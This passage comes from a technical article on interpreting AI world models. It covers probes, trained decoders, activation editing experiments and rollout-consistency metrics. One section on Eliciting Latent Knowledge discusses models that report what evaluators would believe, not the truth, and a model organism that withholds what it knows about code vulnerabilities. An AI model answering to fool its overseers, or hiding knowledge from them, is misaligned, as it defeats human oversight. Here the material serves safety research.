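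With about ten clips per action, a single bowling clip accounts for the difference between archery and bowling. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated patches from the same video as independent observations, and that the real sample size is closer to the number of videos. If each clip counts once, Fisher's exact test gives p = 1 for archery against bowling and about 0.21 for archery against marching. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the symbols distinguish the actions. Even a reliable difference would be hard to attribute to the grip or the movement, because archery clips tend to be filmed outdoors and bowling clips indoors.

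Liu argues that any structure in the symbols must come from V-JEPA 2, since the encoder was frozen and the codebook received no labels. Freezing prevents the encoder from adapting to the codebook, but the codebook can still divide a continuous range of vectors that has no natural groups, as Liu concedes. The results also depended on the codebook's design. Two of the three training settings Liu tried collapsed, and in an earlier version that averaged the patches at each time step, the difference between archery and bowling was not significant (p = 0.357).

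Two of the controls for probes, an untrained encoder and shuffled labels, would help separate the encoder's structure from the codebook's. Here, the labels are action names, shuffled among whole clips. Repeating the procedure with different random starts and numbers of symbols would also help. If different codebooks consistently group the same clips together, but only when the encoder is trained, the groups probably exist in the encoder.

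### Decoders trained afterwards

A picture is the easiest output to interpret, but many world models, even some in the Dreamer family, produce none. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, that do not reconstruct the image. An inspector can freeze such a model, record its latent states with their frames, and train a decoder to draw the frame from the latent. The decoder can then draw the latents predicted in a rollout. orikabeli added a decoder to LeWorldModel to check that edited latents still gave coherent pictures, and used separate networks to measure positions and angles.

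The problem is that a decoder also learns what frames usually look like. If it minimises squared pixel error, the ideal decoder outputs the average of all frames that go with a given latent:

x̂(z) = E[x | z].

Suppose a Breakout latent contains no information about the ball, and the ball is on the left as often as on the right. The decoder then draws a faint ball in both places, which correctly suggests that the position is missing. But a good player keeps the paddle under the ball, so if the latent contains the paddle's position, the decoder can draw a fairly sharp ball above the paddle without any separate information about the ball. A decoder trained to produce realistic images would be even more misleading, since it could draw a sharp ball in a place that is only plausible.

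Decoders also leave things out. A four-pixel ball takes up about 0.1% of a 64 × 64 frame, so a decoder that never draws it has almost the same error as one that does. Other information, such as the ball's velocity, cannot appear in a single still picture.

Rollouts add another difficulty, since a decoder trained on encoded frames may incorrectly decode latents that have drifted from its training data. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022), DreamerV2 received 15 real frames and then predicted the next 35. Objects changed colour and shape in the decoded pictures. The paper attributes this to a failure of memory, which is the natural reading, but the pictures alone can't rule out a decoding error. A probe for colour on the same latents could check whether they still held the right colour.

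An inspector can test a decoder on episodes that break the usual patterns, such as ones where the paddle stays away from the ball. The inspector can also pass the decoded picture back through the encoder and compare the result with the original latent. A large difference means the picture has lost or changed something, but a small one is less informative because the encoder may discard a detail that the decoder added.

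### The diamond and the camera

All of these methods eventually rely on a person to decide what a feature, symbol or picture means. That works as long as the person can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train an AI to report what it knows, including on questions where people cannot verify the answer.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a world model that helps guard a diamond in a vault. The model receives camera images and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show. People approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond still in place. If, under some plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video will still look fine. But the model's latent state may represent the theft, because the model has to compute the effects of the actions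 to predict the video.

The developers could therefore train a second network, called a reporter, to read the latent state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. A direct translator answers from the model's own representation of the diamond, while a human simulator answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe.

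| Case | Diamond | Video | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Present | Shows diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| Clumsy theft | Gone | Shows empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with a fake picture | Gone | Shows diamond | Present | Gone | Present |

If the training data contains only ordinary days and thefts that the camera catches, both reporters get a perfect score. Their answers differ only when someone fools the camera, which is when the developers most need the reporter.

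In a world model, the "human simulator" mistake can be very simple. A model that predicts camera images has to represent what the camera will show, so "the video shows a diamond" may be easier to read from the latent state than "the diamond is in the vault". An ordinary linear probe could learn the first instead of the second. People can misread a sparse autoencoder's features in the same way. If a feature is active whenever the video shows a diamond, a person looking at its top frames will probably name it "diamond present".

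### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

The two reporters agree on ordinary days and clumsy thefts, so a thousand more examples of these would not separate them. Labels for thefts hidden by a fake picture would, but people who judge by the video would label those cases "present", and the direct translator would score worse for answering correctly. Better-informed people or a second camera would expose more thefts, but the ambiguity would remain for any theft that still fooled the people labeling the cases.

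Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own beliefs. An evaluator, which may be a person or an automated check, rewards answers that match its own best guess. An AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator. They prove two main results:

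- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn their pattern, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

Their example for the second result is an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the AI may have learned to predict either which code works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

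The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that training doesn't favour any of the AIs that perform optimally on the training cases over the others. Work on inductive bias shows that real training does favour some solutions, and it may favour the honest one. The theorem shows that behaviour in training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. It also covers only feedback that depends on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave open whether feedback based on a model's internals could do better.

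Their setting is too easy in another respect, because they assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A world model might have no variable for "the diamond", and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

The problem is much smaller when labels come from a simulator or a game's memory, because those labels are correct whatever the screen shows. It matters more for a robot in a real building, where a label such as "the gripper is holding the cup" may come from a person watching a video.

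### Remedies and tests

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered favouring reporters that are simple or fast, on the theory that imitating a person takes more computation than reading off an answer. This could favour the imitator instead if the model's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes even more computation.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) avoided labels about truth altogether. Their method takes a statement and its negation and looks for a direction in a language model's activations that assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises

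(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages assigning one half to both. This works surprisingly well, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) counts it among the evidence that language models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But what a person would believe is also consistent. Someone who thinks the diamond is present also thinks that "the diamond is gone" is false, so a consistency check can't distinguish the two reporters.

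Researchers have also built language models with known hidden knowledge, so they can check the answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an early set by Mallen and colleagues (2023), who trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appears. Probes in the middle layers often still tracked the correct answer when the output was wrong. This is encouraging because it shows that a model can keep the truth in a form probes can read while giving a different answer. But the researchers trained the errors in deliberately and knew the right answers. A model that learned to answer differently from what it knows during ordinary training might store its knowledge differently.

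Two methods from 2026 try to make a model's answers reflect its latent knowledge. *MechELK* finds a "knowledge direction", v, in a language model and adds λv to the activations while the model answers. It chooses the strength λ on questions where the latent knowledge is already known, so the setting may not suit questions nobody can check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. After training, developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned how answers change as evaluators improve, it might extrapolate correctly. It might equally imitate the best evaluator used in training, including that evaluator's blind spots.

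*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents a harder test, a model that withholds what it knows about vulnerabilities in code. Every elicitation method tried on it failed. Its reasoning traces still contained evidence of the withheld solutions, so the methods didn't fail simply because the model lacked the knowledge.

These experiments all use language models, but a version for world models would be fairly easy to build. A researcher could simulate a vault containing a diamond and a camera that an agent can cover with a picture, with the diamond's true position always available from the simulator. The researcher would train a world model on all kinds of episodes, then train a probe only on those where the camera is uncovered and test it on those where the camera is covered. If the probe still gives the diamond's real position, it has learned to translate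 the latent state. If its answer matches the picture instead, it has learned what a viewer would believe. In that case, the researcher could train a second probe on covered episodes, using the true positions as labels, to find out whether the latent state contains the diamond's real position at all.

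## Editing the latent state to test what the model uses

Researchers test whether a world model uses the information in its latent state by editing that state and checking whether the predictions change as the edit implies. Neither probes nor label-free methods can show whether the model uses that information.

### Information a model holds but does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. Their method works as follows:

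1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as whether a word begins a phrase.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common answer (%) | Word prediction before removal (%) | After removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
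|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase far more accurately than chance, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the information hurt prediction.

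The random directions are an essential control because removing grammatical roles deleted 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and losing any 738 would ruin most models. The drop to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The result for parts of speech is much more convincing. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so removing grammatical roles had destroyed other information too.

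"Unused" here means unused for one task at one place in the network. In the test above, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. The network may also have used the information in an earlier layer.

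Later work has made the removal more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than the iterative method in two of three cases. It recommends mean projection, which removes only the directions that separate the classes' average activations, with the LEACE method as a check.

For a world model, the equivalent test is to remove the ball's position from the latent state and see whether the predicted frames get worse. The test has to use a rollout, because in a replay the next real frame would restore the position.

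### Removing, patching or pushing

Removing information from the latent state shows whether a prediction needs it, but not whether the model uses it correctly. Patching can test this, because inserting a latent from a run with the ball on the left should move the predicted ball left if the model uses position correctly. The inserted values come from a real run, so they are fairly realistic, but the two runs must match in everything except the ball's position.

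Pushing along a probe direction needs no second run and can request any position. If a linear probe reads the position as w·h + b, then adding

(δ / ‖w‖²) w

to h changes the probe's reading by exactly δ. This makes it possible to ask for a shift of 8 pixels and check whether the model's prediction shifts by 8 pixels.

The best direction for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one latent number holds the sum of the ball's and the paddle's positions, and another holds the paddle's position alone. A perfect probe for the ball subtracts the second number from the first. To move the ball 10 pixels right, the formula adds 5 to the first number and subtracts 5 from the second, which also moves the paddle 5 pixels left. Editing along the difference between the average latent with the ball further right and the average latent with it further left often avoids this problem,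 provided the paddle's average position is the same in both groups.

In DreamerV3, adding a vector to the sampled zₜ would blend its classes, so it is better to edit hₜ or the logits before sampling.

### Zhang's pushes on IRIS

Zhang, who used probes to find the ball and paddle in IRIS, also shifted the activations h of one transformer layer along the probe directions. The shifted activations were h′ = h + αŵ, where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Zhang then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's original and new predictions of the next image token. The divergence had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the shift, |α|, for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

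The correlation does not support that conclusion, because almost any direction would produce a similar one, even a random direction with a tiny effect. The divergence is zero when α is zero and can't be negative, so for small pushes it grows roughly as cα², where c depends on the direction. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between |α| and cα² is √(15/16), or about 0.968, for any positive c.

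The size of the effect is more informative, and for the ball it was very small. At α = 40, the divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. Replacing the single image token that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle than on the ball. That may be right, but a push of 40 could also correspond to a much larger movement of the paddle than of the ball. Choosing pushes that correspond to the same number of pixels for both would make the comparison fair.

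Two further tests would show whether IRIS really uses the probe directions:

- **Random directions.** Push along, say, 50 random directions by the same distance. The probe direction should have a larger effect than nearly all of them.
- **The requested movement.** Decode the predicted frame, locate the ball and plot its displacement against the displacement requested. A push to the left should move it left, by about the right amount, while the paddle and bricks stay put. The divergence can't test this because it is positive whichever way the ball moves.

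Zhang reports neither. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) did use 50 random directions, on a small DreamerV3 with 12 million parameters. A probe on hₜ learned to detect "confusion", roughly a discounted count of recent high-surprise steps. Removing the probe's direction from hₜ changed the probe's score far more than removing any random direction did. Aadithiyan takes this as evidence that the model uses the probe's direction.

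Removing the direction that a probe reads will change the probe's score, so the edit has to be judged by its effect on something the model itself produces. The error in the next prediction did not clearly change in any of five separately trained models. The edit's effect on the probe's score faded gradually over later steps, so the memory evidently carries the signal forward, but this does not show that the model's predictions depend on it.

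### Measuring whether an edit lasts

An edit may correct the next frame but then lose its effect, since every later prediction builds on the edited one. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the immediate and the lasting effects of edits to DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. The tests used the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun and the pole-balancing task Cartpole.

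Each trial has the following steps:

1. The world model receives real frames, then makes four predictions without new ones.
2. While it makes the next prediction, the researchers edit one activation.
3. The model predicts eight more steps with no further edits.
4. The researchers repeat the rollout without the edit, using the same actions and the same random draws.
5. They score both rollouts against what really happened.

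Sharing the random draws keeps chance differences out of the comparison.

The score q runs from 0 to 100. It measures how well the predicted cart and pole overlap the real ones, or how accurately the model draws Crafter's tiles or CoinRun's terrain. Immediate semantic gain (ISG) is the improvement in the edited prediction, and sustained semantic gain (SSG) is the average improvement over the next eight:

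- ISG = average over events of [ q_edited(0) − q_untouched(0) ]
- SSG = average over events of (1/8) Σ [ q_edited(h) − q_untouched(h) ], summed over h = 1 to 8

The average excludes a few frames that can't be scored. The test set has 229 events from 133 episodes and game levels, and Yao and colleagues ran each event with three random seeds.

The first edit tested was reference activation patching, which replaces the model's activation with the one computed from real observations. In DreamerV3 and STORM, this means replacing the prior's logits partway through a rollout with those of a posterior that includes the real frame. The purpose is to measure how much an edit at that site can achieve.

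Yao and colleagues illustrate the results with a CoinRun event that they picked for its visible repair and later decline. Reference patching raised STORM's terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4% at the edited step, a nearly complete repair. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, but this was still 8.7 points better than the 61.3% without the edit. The gains in this event were unusually large. Across all CoinRun events, STORM's average gains were 6.2 points immediately and 3.4 points over the next eight steps.

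### Ten fitted editors

In practice, an editor has to compute the correction without the reference activation. Yao and colleagues tested ten such editors, each fitted on training events. The editors could use observations up to the edited step but not later frames.

| Editor | How it chooses the change |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average correction in the training events |
| Difference of means | Contrast between activations with high and low values of the target quantity |
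| Inverse probe | Works backwards from a probe to the change that would correct its reading |
| Normalized probe | Combines probe directions scaled to length 1 |
| PCA plus ridge | Linear prediction of how far to move along eight fixed directions, starting from the average correction |
| Carrier | The same, without the average correction |
| Nonlinear MLP | A small neural network in place of the linear prediction |
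| Immediate LoReFT | Learns a few directions and how far to move along them, to make the edited frame match the real one |
| Concept DAS | Learns a part of the activation that reproduces the reference output when swapped in |
| Manifold | Moves along a path through activations recorded in training |

The next table gives the sustained gains in percentage points. The "best" editor is the one that scored highest on the test events, so the table somewhat overstates how well the editors work.

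| Model | Task | Reference patching | Best fitted editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 10.76 | 0.31 (mean) |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 9.01 | 0.32 (Immediate LoReFT) |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 4.14 | 2.25 (normalized probe) |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 1.24 | 0.32 (normalized probe) |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.92 | 3.22 (Immediate LoReFT) |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.20 | 0.38 (carrier) |
| STORM | Crafter | 3.62 | 2.06 (inverse probe) |
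| STORM | Cartpole | 8.90 | 0.66 (nonlinear MLP) |
| STORM | CoinRun | 3.35 | 0.44 (normalized probe) |

Reference patching improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat the best fitted editor in eight. Seven of those eight leads remain clear after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the lead for STORM on Crafter is uncertain. The benefit of reference patching shrank during the rollout in five of the nine combinations.

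The gains are not comparable between models. DreamerV3's gains are small partly because its predictions were already more accurate. On the CoinRun levels used for development, its terrain accuracy without editing was 94%, compared with 91% for STORM and 82% for DIAMOND.

A fitted editor beat reference patching only for DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where it did so with all three random seeds. A random edit of the same size gained only 0.24 points, so the learned direction clearly mattered. Yao and colleagues don't identify why the fitted editor did better. One possibility is that reference patching corrects the logits but leaves hₜ unchanged, including any accumulated errors, while a learned edit can overcorrect the logits to compensate.

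### Why the fitted editors fell short

A correction can be too small or point the wrong way. To separate these faults, Yao and colleagues kept the direction of the reference correction but shrank or stretched it to the size of the fitted edit. The results for Immediate LoReFT on Crafter show both faults:

| Model | Fitted edit | Reference direction at the fitted size | Full reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
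| DIAMOND | 0.18 | 0.48 | 10.76 |
| STORM | −1.07 | 3.43 | 3.62 |

The edit in DIAMOND was too small, since even the reference direction had little effect at the fitted size. In STORM, the edit was large enough but in the wrong direction.

The editors also transferred poorly to new episodes. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 had a lower sustained gain on the test events than on the validation events, and 25 helped in validation but did harm in the test. Some decline was to be expected, because the researchers chose each editor's settings by validation score, so the chosen settings' scores were partly due to luck. Crafter also had only six validation events.

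The training sets were also tiny, with 15 events for Crafter, 23 for CoinRun and 36 for Cartpole. The experiment therefore shows that these editors are unreliable when fitted on so little data, but they might work with thousands of examples, which a simulator could easily provide.

A test with outdated references shows that the content of the correction matters. When the reference for DreamerV3 on Crafter came from images eight steps too old, the immediate gain fell from 2.71 to −0.48 and the sustained gain from 1.24 to 0.42, although the edits were almost the same size on average.

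Yao and colleagues had planned to include Breakout, but their detector could not find the ball in most of the predicted frames. It found the ball in 86% of DIAMOND's frames, 5% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. The STORM model came from an interrupted training run, and other trained copies might do better. Still, anyone testing whether an edit moves the ball should first check that the ball appears in the model's predicted frames. If it does not, a probe on the predicted latents can measure the movement, as long as it is not the probe that supplied the edit's direction.

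### Where an edit persists

Component restoration shows which part of the state carries an edit forward. The researchers make the edit, let the model take one step, and then reset one component to its value in the untouched rollout. If the later benefit disappears, that component was carrying it. If G is the average gain over steps 9 to 24, then

restoration loss = G(edit) − G(edit, then component reset).

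For reference patching on Cartpole, the gains were:

| Model | No reset | Reset the newest content | Reset the older memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 (newest frame) | 11.97 (three earlier frames) |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 (sampled zₜ) | 0.12 (memory hₜ) |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 (sampled zₜ) | 2.74 (transformer's stored history) |

These results fit the architectures. In DIAMOND, a correction can pass forward only through the images the model generates. In DreamerV3, the edit enters through zₜ and the next memory update writes its effect into hₜ, so resetting zₜ after that no longer matters. STORM passes information along both routes, so resetting either removes about half of the benefit.

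The pattern is not universal. For one editor on CoinRun, DIAMOND's three earlier frames mattered more than the newest one.

Resetting one component also creates a state that neither rollout produced, and the mismatch alone could do damage. Yao and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure after random edits of the same size, for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and for STORM on Cartpole and Crafter. In five of twelve comparisons, resetting a component did clearly more damage after the meaningful edit than after the random one. The largest difference, 4.62 points, was for DreamerV3's memory. They did not run this control for DIAMOND. As a check on the procedure, resetting both components restored the unedited rollout exactly.

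The DreamerV3 result has a practical use. Someone who wants a lasting change could try editing hₜ directly, although RolloutFaith did not test that.

### Training an editor on later frames

Immediate LoReFT learns to improve the edited frame, while the sustained gain depends on the frames that follow. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, on its later consequences. It makes the same kind of edit, but training runs the frozen world model four steps further and minimises

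L = (1/4) Σ ‖ predicted frame(t+k) − real frame(t+k) ‖², summed over k = 1 to 4.

The table gives the gain for Immediate LoReFT, followed by the gain for Delayed LoReFT.

| Model | Task | Edited frame | Next eight steps | Steps 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | −0.50 → −0.27 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 1.21 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.32 → 3.24 | 0.01 → 1.20 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 0.66 → −8.67 | 0.39 → −1.17 | 2.29 → 1.13 |
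| DreamerV3 | Crafter | −0.21 → −0.06 | −0.12 → −0.17 | −0.16 → −0.23 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 2.57 → 2.39 | 3.22 → 3.46 | 4.56 → 4.89 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 0.67 |
| STORM | Crafter | −1.27 → −3.73 | −1.07 → −0.60 | −1.88 → −1.63 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 0.82 → −1.21 | 0.59 → 0.75 | 1.45 → 1.16 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 0.03 → −1.51 | 0.08 → −1.06 | −0.26 → 0.00 |

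Delayed training did better in three of nine cases on the edited frame, five of nine over the next eight steps and six of nine over steps 17–24. Yao and colleagues see this increase as a sign that training on later frames makes edits last. The idea is sensible, but five or six out of nine is not much better than chance, and several of the differences are tiny. Only DIAMOND on Cartpole showed a large, sustained improvement, with a confidence interval far from zero.

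The editor probably damages the edited frame because the delayed loss excludes that frame and nothing else in training prevents the damage. On CoinRun, the edits to DIAMOND were more than twice as large as the reference corrections. Adding the edited frame to the loss would be an easy fix to try.

### Low-rank carriers

The carrier in the list of editors comes from Liu and Chen's *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), where it worked much better. Their world model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide in a box. It receives noisy numerical positions and velocities, not images. They aimed to change one disc's velocity with a single edit and have the model continue correctly for twelve steps.

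They built the editor in four stages:

1. Run the model on 1,024 pairs of situations that differ only in one velocity component of one disc, and record the difference in the latent state for each pair.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of these differences. These directions form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Fit a linear map from the discs' true state and the requested change to a short list of coefficients, c.
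4. At test time, compute c and apply the edit once: z′ = z + Uc.

Liu and Chen found that four directions were enough and that one or two were too few, but they did not test three. They warn against interpreting the four directions as physical variables, though the number isn't surprising, since the two discs have four velocity components to edit, two each.

They then fixed all the settings and repeated the procedure on three newly trained models. It passed on two but fell short on the third, where 71% of the edits met all the criteria on trajectories without collisions. Random edits of equal size passed on none of the three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc failed, as they should. The same editor could also change both velocity components of a disc at once, although it was fitted only on changes to one component at a time.

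After one step, less than 3% of the effect's strength remained in the four directions, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions of the state. Changing the state along these directions influences the model's dynamics, but most of the processing happens outside them.

Liu and Chen's attempt to edit positions shows why controls are necessary. The edited rollouts met the accuracy criteria in all three models they tried, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit. The position changes were evidently too small for the criteria to detect, so the test could not show whether the edit worked.

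These results come from favourable conditions. The model had trained on examples of the same velocity changes, and the editor received the discs' true state. In RolloutFaith, an adapted carrier gained 1.09 points for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and less than 0.4 everywhere else. That version had far fewer training examples and had to correct whole images, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

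### Feedback steering

Another approach is to keep correcting the model instead of editing it once. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) does this with robot models that predict both future video and the robot's actions. These models often fail when someone moves the camera, changes the gripper's starting position or adds noise to the images.

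Hong and colleagues recorded activations with and without each disturbance and took the average difference as a steering direction, v. The simplest method adds a fixed multiple of v every time. Their feedback method, WA-LQR, first compresses the activation to a short vector z and measures how far it is from a target strength β along v. It then adds a correction of

K (β − v·z) v,

where K comes from a standard method in control theory that balances accuracy against the size of the correction. It repeats this at each layer and denoising step, so an activation that is already on target receives no correction.

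| Model | Disturbance | No steering (% success) | Fixed push (% success) | Feedback (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
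| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Feedback helped Cosmos-Policy with all three disturbances. The gains for the camera and gripper disturbances are a little more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably real but imprecisely estimated. Feedback made no clear difference for LingBot-VA, while the fixed push considerably worsened its performance with noisy images. The averages cover only selected tasks, because Hong and colleagues grouped tasks in which Cosmos-Policy represented a disturbance similarly.

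They could partly predict which models would respond to steering by reducing the activations to three dimensions and checking whether a linear classifier could tell disturbed inputs from normal ones. The classifier usually could for Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT but not for LingBot-VA, and better separation went with larger gains from steering. This check is quick and worth doing before building an editor.

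Feedback steering is more useful for improving a model's behaviour than for finding out how it works. Because the correction is applied continuously, success doesn't show that the change would persist without it. Pushing the latent state by the same amount in a random direction would help to show whether the direction matters or whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

### What a successful edit proves

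If an edit moves the predicted ball by the requested distance, leaves the paddle alone, lasts through a rollout and works clearly better than random edits of the same size, then the world model's later computations can respond to the ball's position at the edited site. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the position than a probe score is. It doesn't prove that the model depends on that site, because another part of the state may hold a second copy of the position. Removing one copy and then both would test that. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because an unedited copy may have cancelled the change.

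A more serious problem is that the edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and the model may respond to it abnormally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce such unnatural activations. Even patching in natural values can do so. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations with three popular methods: adding mean differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned subspaces.

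Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the unnatural part of the edit, v, satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't change the layer's output. Others can produce a false confirmation. For example, a unit might move the predicted ball left only when a certain latent number exceeds 10. If that number never exceeds 6 in ordinary play, the unit is always off. A researcher who sets the number to 12 will see the ball move left, as expected, and wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this number to place the ball.

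An edit can also have side effects that the chosen measurement misses. It may move the ball correctly in the next frame but also change the predicted reward, or cause an error that appears only when the ball reaches the paddle. Recording the output of every prediction head over a full rollout makes these effects easier to catch.

Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for edits that use learned subspaces. They add a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this penalty reduced the divergence between the two without making the edits less accurate.

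For other edits, a researcher can measure the distance from each edited latent to its nearest neighbours among recorded latents and compare it with the usual distance between neighbours. The edit should also work when it is small enough to stay within the range the latent covers in ordinary play. If the ball moves only when the edit goes beyond that range, the model probably doesn't use that direction in ordinary play.

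## Comparing imagined futures with real ones

Even if an edit shows that a world model uses an object's position, the model may still predict the object's motion wrongly. The encoder computes the current latent state from real observations, but the transition computes every later state without them. Suppose a latent gives the angle of a falling pole exactly but its speed 20% too low. A probe for the angle gets a perfect score, yet the imagined pole falls further behind the real one at every step. Finding such errors requires running the model forward and comparing its predictions with what really happened under the same actions.

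### What a faithful model would do

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give an exact standard for this comparison. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after action a, r(s) the latent that the encoder produces in state s, and f̂ the model's transition. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
2. r never gives two different states the same latent.

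The first condition means that predicting in latent space gives the same result as carrying out the action and encoding the outcome. If it holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because

f̂(f̂(r(s), a), b) = f̂(r(f(s, a)), b) = r(f(f(s, a), b)).

The second condition rules out collapse, in which every state gets the same latent. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a LeWorldModel trained without the loss term that prevents collapse. Its prediction error was about 10,000 times lower than normal, but its success rate fell on every task.

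### Latent rollout consistency

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how closely a trained model meets the first condition. The researchers encode the start of each recorded episode e, roll the model forward H steps with the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent ẑ with the latent z encoded from the real observations. For each latent number j they compute

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σₑ (zₑⱼ − ẑₑⱼ)² / Vⱼ, with Vⱼ = Σₑ (zₑⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²,

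where z̄ⱼ is the average over episodes at step H. They then average over the latent numbers, weighting each by its variation:

LRC(H) = Σⱼ Vⱼ R²ⱼ / Σⱼ Vⱼ.

This simplifies to 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total variation, so LRC can be interpreted like an ordinary R². DreamerV3 samples its predictions, so a single rollout could differ from the real outcome by chance. For that model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts from each starting state.

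The weighting can hide an important error. Suppose one latent number accounts for 99% of the variation and the model predicts it perfectly, while the remaining number, the only one that carries the pole's speed, has an R² of 0. LRC is still 0.99. LRC can also be high because little changes in H steps, so the researchers also score persistence, the prediction that nothing will change.

### Three deliberate faults

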